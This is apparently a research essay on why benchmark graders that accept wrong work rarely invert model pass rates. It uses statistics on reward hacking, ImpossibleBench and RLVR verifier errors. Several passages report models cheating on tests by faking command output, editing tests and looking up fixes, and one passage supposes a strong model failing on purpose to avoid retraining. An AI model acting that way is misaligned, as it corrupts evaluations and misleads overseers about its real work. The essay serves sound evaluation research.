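A more serious objection is that a patch can differ from the reference solution and still be valid. In one Django task, the description specifies a result for an empty list. The attacker's patch handles an empty list, while the reference solution handles any empty collection. The task is hackable by Rajan's definition, although the patch arguably meets the description. Rajan also read the patches before running them and labelled 7 of the 18 differing patches borderline. Three of the 11 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 hacked count as hacked only because of borderline patches. If those three are no longer counted as hacked, the rate falls from 22.4% to 16.3%.

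Wang and colleagues, whose method Rajan adapted, often met this uncertainty when they examined 77 passing patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the description didn't specify the behaviour. In one such case, the project's own fix keeps a figure's drawing surface available after the program saves and reloads the figure, whereas the patch leaves it empty.

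Rajan's work on training data leads to a similar discount. Among 873 passing attempts behind an open coding agent, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference solution on an input that the description mentions. Running the code establishes that two patches differ, but someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. A model that reviewed the 169 attempts judged only 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of all the attempts. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 but added 32 others, so the rate is between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on how the two reviews are combined. No person checked any of them.

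Defenders of pass rates can also reply that even a weak signal helps reviewers decide what to review first. Rajan's results don't contradict this. A grader can't have rewarded wrong work from the panel on a task that the panel never passed, so someone looking for loose tests can start with the tasks that models pass more often than expected. The success of OpenAI's filter for SWE-Bench Pro is little evidence about pass rates alone, because the filter analyzed the tasks and the attempts themselves.

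The case for such a queue also depends on what direct testing costs. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls for the three attacks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the comparison scripts, or about 30 cents per task, plus a few hours of computing. Mechanize's estimate for training compute is far higher, at $2,400 per task. A developer who has reference solutions could afford to attack every task and save the expensive human review for patches that pass but behave differently from the reference. Pass rates are more useful for tasks without a reference solution, though it is also harder to check whether a suspicious task of that kind is really at fault.

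## Why graders that accept wrong work often show no inversion

A loose grader can pass wrong work from every model in a panel. The pass rates invert only if weak models gain far more from this than strong ones. If strong models gain as much or more, pass rates still rise with model strength and the task looks sound.

### When an error reverses the order

Let s be the chance that a model truly solves a task, and h the chance that the grader accepts an attempt that doesn't solve it. For a grader that accepts all correct work,

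pass rate = s + (1 − s)h

Such a grader fails an attempt only if the attempt doesn't solve the task and the grader catches it, so the failure rate is (1 − s)(1 − h). As ability rises, 1 − s shrinks, and the pass rate can fall only if 1 − h grows by a larger factor. If s′ and h′ are the changes in s and h per unit of ability, the condition is

−h′ / (1 − h) > s′ / (1 − s)

Suppose a weak model solves a task 10% of the time and a strong one 60%, so 90% of the weak model's attempts and 40% of the strong model's are wrong. For an inversion, where the weak model has the higher pass rate, the grader must reject the strong model's wrong attempts at more than 2.25 times (0.9/0.4) the rate at which it rejects the weak model's. Even if it rejects all of the strong model's wrong attempts, it must accept over 56% of the weak model's. A grader that accepted half of the weak model's wrong attempts and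 none of the strong model's would still give pass rates of 55% and 60%.

For wrong rejection, let r be the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution. If it accepts no wrong work,

pass rate = s(1 − r)

If the grader rejects the same fraction r of every model's correct solutions, all the pass rates fall by the same factor and keep their order. The order reverses if r rises steeply with ability, for instance because strong models more often use valid methods that the test writers did not foresee. In this example, a grader that accepts all of the weak model's correct solutions has to reject more than 83% of the strong model's to reverse the order.

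| Grader's error | Weak model (solves 10%) | Strong model (solves 60%) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 30% of both models' wrong attempts | 37% | 72% | Normal |
| Accepts 10% of the weak model's wrong attempts and 80% of the strong model's | 19% | 92% | Normal |
| Accepts 80% of the weak model's wrong attempts and 10% of the strong model's | 82% | 64% | Inverted |
| Rejects none of the weak model's correct solutions and 90% of the strong model's | 10% | 6% | Inverted |

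The profile of 19% and 92% is the most misleading. About a third of the strong model's passes are wrong, yet this task would score better than a sound one on a correlation or a fitted curve, because the models' pass rates differ by 73 percentage points while their true success rates differ by 50.

A grader with a wrong answer key makes both errors. Because r is 1, the pass rate s(1 − r) + (1 − s)h reduces to (1 − s)h. If 30% of each model's wrong answers match the key, the weak model passes 27% of the time and the strong one 12%. The weak model passes more often even though h is the same for both, which helps explain why Truong and colleagues, and Land and Bikel, are so successful at finding wrong keys.

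### What models can exploit when asked

How often loose graders cause inversions therefore depends on how h changes with model strength. Researchers have measured how well models exploit a grader when asked to and how often they do so unasked. Models in a panel normally get ordinary instructions, so their pass rates reflect what they do unasked. Tests that ask models to exploit the grader are a better guide to the behavior that training might later produce.

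In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attack 1,860 terminal tasks from five benchmarks. They told each model to pass without doing the task, and no model saw the grader's code. A language model then judged whether each of the 4,848 passing attempts was a hack or a proper solution. It labelled 3,632 as hacks, across 409 tasks (22%). The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

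One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An attacker replaced the command that lists the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines, and the grader accepted it.

The audit doesn't give separate rates for the three models, but *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists results by model. It reports the same number of hacks as the audit but counts only 331 tasks as hackable. The last column of the table is an estimate of h calculated from the paper's counts.

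| Model | Attempts | Hacked | Solved properly | Failed | Share of unsolved attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 45% | 42% | 13% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 69% | 2% | 29% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 61% | 9% | 30% | 67% |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest share of hacks but the highest h, because it often solved the task despite being asked to cheat. These figures are weak evidence about strength, because the three models were similarly strong and the researchers had selected the tasks because at least one attack on each had succeeded.

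Zeng and colleagues also tested newer models on three sets of tasks. KernelBench tasks require writing faster programs for graphics chips, and SETA is a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks. Each cell shows the share of attempts that passed when the model was asked to do the task properly, then the share that were successful hacks when it was asked to cheat.

| Model | Terminal Bench | KernelBench | SETA |
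|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% / 69.9% | 98.7% / 93.1% | 95.3% / 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% / 43.5% | 95.6% / 85.5% | 94.2% / 69.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% / 23.2% | 92.5% / 50.9% | 92.5% / 71.2% |

The models that are better at the tasks are also better at cheating on them, except on SETA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cheats slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Rajan likewise found that a stronger attacker hacked more than twice as many tasks as a weaker one. On Terminal Bench, part of the stronger models' advantage seems to come from guessing what the grader checks. When the attackers could read the grader's code, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 82.4%, though Claude Opus 5 still led with 99.3%.

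The researchers then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, find and repair loopholes in the Terminal Bench graders. Claude Opus 5's success rate at cheating without the grader's code fell from 69.9% to 12.1%, but the pass rates of models asked to do the tasks properly changed by only about two points. A panel would have produced nearly the same average pass rates with the loose graders as with the repaired ones. These averages cover 102 tasks, all of which GPT-5.6 Luna could solve. Pass rates on single tasks could have changed more.

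Careless repairs had a much more visible effect. When the researchers left out the steps that check whether correct solutions still pass, Claude Opus 5's pass rate on proper attempts fell from 93.1% to 71.2%. One repaired grader for an image-classification task accepted all 11 existing solutions but rejected a new, valid one because the repair had left out a file that the solution needed. Models that organise their work in unusual ways are more likely to be wrongly rejected like this. The stronger model in the password-manager case from *CalibForge* failed for a similar reason, but nobody seems to have measured how often graders wrongly reject mainly strong models' work.

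### What models exploit unasked

Two models can be equally good at finding exploits but differ greatly in how often they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time and Qwen less than 5%.

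In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect of a loophole on pass rates more directly. Jain works at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own model, Composer 2.5. The tasks come from SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bugs that projects have since fixed, so a model may find the fix online or in the project's history. Jain ran the models once with access to these sources and once with that access largely blocked. If we take the blocked score as s, the two scores give an estimate of h.

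| Model (highest effort where available) | Access open | Access blocked | Estimated h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 51% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 27% |

Among the Claude models, h rises with strength, and the loophole widens Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 6 points to almost 15. An auditor who looked only at these three models would see a good benchmark that separates them clearly. Composer 2.5 reveals the loophole because it scores below Opus 4.6 with internet access blocked and above it with access open, but a developer would recognize this only if they already knew that Composer 2.5 was the weaker model. The estimates of h are rough because blocking the internet may also remove some legitimate help. GPT models generally gained less from open access, and GPT-5.5 gained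 no more than GPT-5.4.

The trend among newer models doesn't always go up. Luo and colleagues, who found copied solutions when they reviewed passing attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, also compared successive releases. The table gives numbers of tasks. "Other unearned" means that the pass did not reflect a real solution, but there was too little evidence that the model had cheated deliberately.

| Model | Tasks | Passed | Deliberate exploit | Other unearned |
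|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (three attempts per task) | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

Fable 5.1 passed 16 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which is a real inversion if Fable 5.1 is the stronger model. Fable 5.1 did better on MCP Atlas, a tool-use test where both models rarely cheated. On SWE-Bench Pro, passes without an exploit rose from 13 to 32. If we count only those passes as solved tasks, s rose from 19% to 46% and h fell from 68% to 11%, much like the example with pass rates of 82% and 64%.

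Fable 5 could probably have solved some of the tasks whose answers it looked up, so 19% understates its ability. Luo and colleagues also kept each model's original test conditions, which did not always give the same access to the internet and project history. Restricted access could therefore explain part of the fall in exploits.

GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 tasks, so their pass rates don't show that 30% of one model's passes and 70% of the other's were unearned. GPT-5.1 Codex's unearned passes were mostly for inadequate work with no clear sign of cheating, while GPT-5.6 Sol's mostly came from cheating.

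Such accidental passes can make h higher for weak models. EleutherAI found that the small Qwen 3 4B often overlooked unusual inputs even in honest attempts, so it did well on graders whose tests left those inputs out. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern on long programming tasks. Weak and strong models scored almost equally well on visible tests, but weak models did much worse on hidden ones.

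Even a grader that accepts a larger share of the weak model's wrong attempts usually makes the two pass rates nearly equal before it reverses their order. In the example with true success rates of 10% and 60%, a grader that accepted 94% of the weak model's wrong attempts and 88% of the strong model's would pass both models about 95% of the time, so the task would just look easy.

Other comparisons show no consistent link between a model's strength and how often it cheats. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more than 86% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases. *ProgramBench* (2026) gave models internet access but told them not to cheat, and judges still flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up source code.

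The evidence suggests that loose graders usually leave the order of the models' pass rates intact or flatten the differences between them. An inversion is most likely when a new model stops using a loophole that its predecessor used heavily. Training choices seem to matter at least as much as strength, so a developer can't assume that h either rises or falls along the panel.

### Tasks that no correct solution can pass

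On ordinary tasks, h is hard to measure because someone has to separate real solutions from wrong ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so s is zero and the pass rate equals h.

ImpossibleBench takes programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithm problems, and uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the descriptions. In a one-off task, one expected value is wrong. For example, the description may imply that a function should return 2 for a certain input, while the test requires 3. In a conflicting task, the tests require both answers. The instructions say to follow the description, and the strictest version tells the model to stop and report a faulty test. A model can pass only by breaking these instructions, for instance by editing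 the tests or writing a special case for the faulty one.

The researchers checked the changed SWE-bench tests by running them on the project's original fix and on an empty patch. They removed any task that either patch passed, which was 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. However, both patches also fail when the test file doesn't run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks because the changes had broken the test files. A model can hardly pass such a task without repairing the file, so these tasks probably lowered the measured rates.

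In the original results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It was also the best tested model on the unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, though in the same results Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as the model. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones, while o3 went from over 85% to 33%. The two models cheat at similar rates under the loose wording, but o3 cheats far more often under the strict wording. How the models in a panel rank on a loose grader can therefore depend on the prompt.

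Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three current Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version.

| Model, weakest to strongest | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3%) | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |

The middle model cheats most, so h, the share of wrong attempts the grader accepts, neither rises nor falls steadily with strength. Suppose these models correctly solved another task 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and its grader accepted their wrong attempts at the one-off rates. They would pass 32%, 72% and 72% of the time. Even a drop in h from 43% to 6% would only make the two stronger models' pass rates equal, without inverting them.

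Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found much higher rates in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, where GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 each passed between 78% and 100% of the study's impossible tasks. Differences in instructions and tools could explain much of the contrast with Ghosh's results, so ranking models across the two studies would be a mistake. GLM-5.2 passed the fewest impossible tasks of the four but was the most likely to read answers that the researchers had planted in terminal tasks. A model's tendency to cheat therefore also depends on the kind of loophole.

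Impossible tasks are also a limited guide to training environments because the models can usually see the faulty test and write code to fit it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to almost zero. Many training environments hide their tests too, so wrong passes there may come more from honest mistakes that the tests miss.

### Why a profile can go out of date

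A panel shows how its own models behave on a task before training begins. If the grader rewards wrong work, training can raise the trained model's h far above that of any reference model.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens (RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards). Let p be the share of attempts that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of correct attempts is then p(1 − q). The analysis assumes that the grader accepts all correct work. Over a short stretch of training, correctness falls if

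p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p)

Suppose the grader accepts 60% of attempts (p) and 30% of the accepted attempts are wrong (q), so 42% of all attempts are correct. If p rises by one point and q by two, the left side is 0.012 and the right side is 0.007. The acceptance rate rises to 61%, but the share of all attempts that are correct falls to about 41.5%.

Moya and colleagues identify two effects that can push q up. First, training reinforces wrong accepted attempts in proportion to how common they are. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour wrong accepted answers even more, because they share features that the update strengthens. The second effect can also push q down and outweigh the first.

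In simple simulations, the result depended on the starting value of q. When q started at 10%, acceptance and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Two models with the same pass rate before training can therefore have very different results after it.

The researchers also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the correct pair. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the grader accepts and 40% answers that it rejects. A model that reproduced this mixture would have a pass rate of 60% and an h of 43%. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test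 prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, which puts h at about 99%.

Running the same panel again during training would not reveal this change, because the reference models stay the same. A developer could instead run saved copies of the model in training, but their pass rates would rise just as they would if the model were learning the task. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, answers and verdicts looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Knowing which of several models are stronger adds some outside information, but it exposes the fault only if the wrong acceptances put the models' pass rates in a different order.

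Checking a sample of accepted answers works better. When the researchers used such checks to correct the training, the model reached 97.2% correctness with every accepted answer checked and 95.2% with a quarter checked. The task had clear right answers, so the checks were reliable. Reliable checks would be harder to ensure for office work or large programs.

The shift can be slow. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 8B and 14B on tasks with exploitable graders, using many variants of reinforcement learning, and the models learned to exploit the graders very slowly unless prompted to. In one run, the gap between the loose grader's rewards and a secure grader's grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest but buggy programs that passed the loose tests.

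## When a sound task favours the weaker model

Loose graders often leave pass rates in the expected order, but a sound task can produce an inversion, where the weaker model passes more often than the stronger one. If most inversions are false alarms like this, reviewers will spend most of their time on sound tasks. Chance alone causes many inversions when each model makes only a few attempts. Refusals, time limits and differences in skill cause others, and more attempts won't remove those.

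### How often chance puts the weaker model ahead

Suppose a strong model truly passes a sound task 50% of the time and a weak one 40%. With four attempts each, the chances of each number of passes are:

| Passes out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 6.3% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Weak model | 13.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 15.4% | 2.6% |

The weak model finishes ahead in 26% of such comparisons. We calculate this by multiplying the chance of each result for the strong model by the chance that the weak model beats that result, then adding the products. The two models tie another 26% of the time, so the strong model leads in fewer than half of the comparisons.

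Suppose that 5% of 1,000 tasks are flawed and that all the sound ones have these pass rates. A simple rule flags every task that the weak model passes more often than the strong one. A stricter rule flags a task only if the strong model fails all four attempts and the weak one passes all four, which has a 0.16% chance of happening on a sound task (0.0625 × 0.0256). We assume that the simple rule catches half of the flawed tasks and the strict rule catches a fifth. These catch rates and the 5% share are illustrative, not measured.

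| Rule | Flawed tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model ahead | 25 of 50 | 246 of 950 | 9% |
| Strong 0 of 4, weak 4 of 4 | 10 of 50 | 1.5 of 950 | 87% |

The strict rule's flags are far more reliable, but it catches only 10 of the 50 flawed tasks, and even that may be optimistic. When a wrong answer key gives the weak model a pass rate of 75% and the strong one 10%, the rule catches the task 21% of the time, but it almost never catches a loose test that both models exploit. If only half of the flawed tasks had a wrong key like this, the rule would find about five of the 50, and 77% of its flags would be right.

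Chance inversions are more likely in larger panels. Six models form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good at a task, their pass rates would fall in the expected order only once in 720 times, ignoring ties. A rule that flags any inverted pair would therefore flag nearly every such task.

### Testing the whole profile

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BSDProbe, which avoids this problem by testing all the models' pass rates on a question together. The researchers rank six models by their accuracy on a benchmark and collect 20 answers from each model to each question. They then measure how much worse the fit to the results becomes when they require that the true pass rates never fall as the models get stronger.

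They first find the best non-decreasing fit, merging neighbouring pass rates into their average wherever they fall, until no falls remain. The loss is

D = 2 × (ℓ(observed rates) − ℓ(fitted rates))

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, the sum over models of k ln p + (20 − k) ln(1 − p), with k the number of passes and p the pass rate. If the observed rates never fall, D is zero. If the only fall is from ten passes to eight between two neighbours, D is about 0.4.

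One GSM8K question produces a much larger loss. Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM until 11 PM, and the question asks for the total. The correct answer is 1,800, but the key contains 360 because the reference solution uses 11 AM instead of 11 PM. The six models, from weakest to strongest, pass 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times. Merging leaves all six with a shared rate of 28/120, or 23%. The log-likelihood drops from −24.6 to −65.2, so D is 81.1.

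Hu and colleagues test whether chance could explain a loss by simulating 217 profiles that never fall, 200,000 times each. For each profile, they calculate the share of simulations with a loss at least as large as the real one, and they flag the question if the highest share is 5% or less. No simulation produced a loss as large as the stapling question's.

The test used three panels. Two each had models of increasing size from a single family, Qwen3 in one and Qwen2.5 in the other, and the third mixed Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The table shows the share of questions flagged.

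| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| PopQA (general knowledge) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
| GSM8K | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

The test is designed to flag at most 5% of the questions on which the true order holds. Chance could therefore explain every flag on GSM8K with the Qwen2.5 panel, but only a small part of those on GPQA. Because the limit applies to each question separately, chance alone could produce about 700 flags among MMLU's 14,042 questions.

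Hu and colleagues say the flags "guide review without confirming content defects", and list specialised models and scoring problems as other possible causes. They published six flagged questions, one from each benchmark, and found a fault in each question or in how they had processed it. In the MMLU question, for instance, two options name the same fallacy, but only one counts as correct. They don't report how many flagged questions they inspected, so readers can't calculate from the paper what share of the flags are right.

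### Why half of GPQA can look suspicious

Land and Bikel tested 114 models on 165 GPQA Diamond questions and found only six on which pass rates fell as models got stronger. They looked for an overall fall, whereas BSDProbe can flag a question for a single sharp dip, and GPQA Diamond is a selected subset of GPQA. Even so, the contrast suggests that most of BSDProbe's GPQA flags do not come from wrong answer keys.

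Guessing could explain many of the questions where a weaker model beats a stronger one. The two smallest Qwen3 models score 29% and 30% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. A model that doesn't know an answer may still choose the same option nearly every time, so its 20 answers amount to a single guess. If six models each settled on one of the four options at random, then on 73% of sound questions at least one model would pass all 20 times while a stronger one never passed. This is an extreme case, because stronger models do know some of the answers and real models don't always repeat themselves. The pass rates on such a question really are out of order, even though the question is sound.

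The choice of panel also matters, as GSM8K's jump from 3.8% to 28.1% shows. Models from one family share much of their training, so the larger ones probably tend to solve what the smaller ones solve. Models from different families have different gaps, and their ranking is less certain, since four of the six mixed models score between 92.0% and 94.5% on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues write that they ranked the models separately for each benchmark, but they also list a single order for both mathematics benchmarks. A single order would misplace at least one model, because GLM-4-32B comes first on MATH and third on GSM8K.

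Many of the flags change when the test uses fewer answers or fewer models. With five answers per model instead of 20, the Qwen3 panel reached the same decision on 65% of GPQA questions and 94% of GSM8K questions. The GSM8K figure is only slightly above the 91% agreement that a test that flagged nothing would reach. With 20 answers but only three models, including the weakest and the strongest, agreement with the full test on GPQA was between 66% and 76%.

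### Different mixes of skill

A model that is stronger overall can still be weaker at some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that explain the most variation between models. The main combination gives every benchmark a positive weight and explains about half of the variation. A second, of borderline statistical significance, separates models that are good at agentic tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end are all Claude models, and the five at the other end, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI. A Claude model could therefore beat a generally stronger GPT model on a computer-use task, or lose to a weaker one on a mathematics problem, even when the task is sound.

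Epoch AI also measured how closely scores on each benchmark correlate with its general capability index. The median correlation was 0.90 and the lowest was 0.46. If the scores are normally distributed, the model with the lower index would do better on the benchmark in 14% of random pairs at a correlation of 0.90, and in 35% at 0.46. These inversions should be more common on individual tasks, which are noisier than whole benchmarks, and less common in a panel of models with large gaps in strength.

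Inversions are also common between successive models. The Decoder reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks.

### Refusals and deliberate failure

Safety filters can make a strong model score lower than a weaker one. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with filters that screen prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 scored 84–93% on ProgramBench and the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%, but Fable 5's filters block the tasks. A panel containing Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would show inversions throughout the benchmark, caused only by the filters.

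The effect can be large even when the filters block only some tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5.1 is also one of two versions of a single model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It needed a fallback model for 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores of 22.90% with the fallback and 10.69% without it.

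When a strong model on the panel falls back to a weaker one, some of the passes and failures recorded under the strong model's name belong to the weaker model. Anthropic's coding software, Claude Code, recorded Fable 5's switches to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find them.

Refusals also depend on the agent software, the program that lets a model use tools and carry out a task. On one of its biology benchmarks, LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with software called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Opus 5, by contrast, had refused more with Claude Code on most of the benchmarks.

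Open-weight models often refuse fewer requests, so they can score higher than stronger closed models. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on security tasks and checked a large subset of the solutions automatically. Five of the seven closed models refused 28–62% of the safe requests. The three open models rarely refused and had the highest success rates on safe requests, at 62–68%. Saebo and colleagues attribute the open models' lead partly to their willingness to answer and partly to their skill.

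A developer can correct for refusals by leaving them out of the pass rate, as *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) does. Suppose a strong model refuses 40% of its attempts and passes 70% of the rest, while a weak model never refuses and passes 50%. The raw pass rates are 42% and 50%, but without the refusals they are 70% and 50%, and the inversion disappears. The correction is unreliable when few attempts remain. On another of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 answered only seven of 100 tasks.

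A strong model could also fail on purpose without refusing, for instance if it infers that a high score would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it. A weaker model that doesn't infer this would pass more often, and the pass rates would look like those produced by a wrong answer key. More attempts wouldn't distinguish the two causes. A reviewer would have to look for signs of intent in the transcripts, or give the model similar tasks without the incentive to fail and see whether it does better.

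### Time limits, token limits and agent software

Models that reason at length can reach the limit on response length before they finish. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) describes an experiment that limited each response to 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Only reasoning models hit the limit, most often on questions that asked them to sort items by several criteria, though GPT-5 almost never hit it even on those.

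*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) finds that model rankings change with the token limit. Some of these changes, including one on a set of mathematics problems at 4,096 tokens, disappeared when the researchers controlled for cut-off answers. Others remained, so a developer can't remove every inversion just by making sure that all the models finish their answers.

On long tasks, tight limits tend to hide what the strongest models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use ten million tokens or more. The Decoder reports that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget. A check with a small token budget could therefore make a new model look no better than its predecessor.

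Time limits also cause many failures. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 518 of 660 unresolved runs (79%) ended because they reached the 90-minute limit. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model, so a little more time would probably not have been enough. Excluding attempts that ran out of time, as one would exclude refusals, could therefore make a slow model look better than it is, so it is safer to rerun them with a longer limit.

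Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested longer time limits in *Benchmarks as Software*, using a repaired version of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0. At the standard limits, more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's agent software, than with a general-purpose alternative called Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the limits were 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. A strong model in slow software could therefore score below a weaker one in fast software, and a developer might blame the grader.

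Terminal-Bench now gives models eight hours for every task, and reports that frontier models rarely or never run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit time or output limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

### Tasks on which size or longer reasoning hurts

Before reasoning models became common, researchers collected tasks on which larger models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. One such task, hindsight neglect, came from a 2022 competition called the Inverse Scaling Prize. It asks a model whether a bet was worth taking. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the test question breaks that link. For instance, a person might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, which is a bad bet even if the person wins. *Agentic Large Language Models*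 (2026) shows that models started near chance on this task and fell below it at around 10²² training operations.

Newer models have largely overcome these problems. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Most of the models were nearly perfect on hindsight neglect, and all three scored above 98% on a logic task that had misled larger models. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, except that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with it on a task about finishing familiar phrases in unfamiliar ways. Inverse scaling on these older tasks is therefore unlikely to explain an inversion between two recent strong models.

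Gema and colleagues also built new tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model has to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but only 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to each question to 30% on its longest. This comparison may overstate the harm from longer reasoning, because a model that is already confused may write more. R1's accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set its reasoning budget.

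These models date from 2025, and the distractions may not affect newer ones. But the result matters for panels like NVIDIA's, which combine models that answer directly with models that reason first, because a reasoning model can score lower than a direct one on an easy, correctly graded question.

### How to reduce false alarms

More attempts help little if the rule stays the same. When the strong model's true pass rate is 50% and the weak model's is 40%, the weak model still finishes ahead about 21% of the time after 20 attempts each, and 7% of the time after 100. More attempts help mainly by letting a developer require a large gap without missing most of the flawed tasks. With 20 attempts each, a rule that requires the weak model to lead by at least 30 percentage points flags about 0.8% of the sound tasks. It also catches nearly every task on which a wrong answer key gives the weak model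 a 75% pass rate and the strong model 10%. If half of the 50 flawed tasks in the earlier example were like this, the rule would flag about 25 of them and eight sound tasks. About 76% of its flags would be right, which is similar to the strict four-attempt rule, but it would find five times as many flaws.

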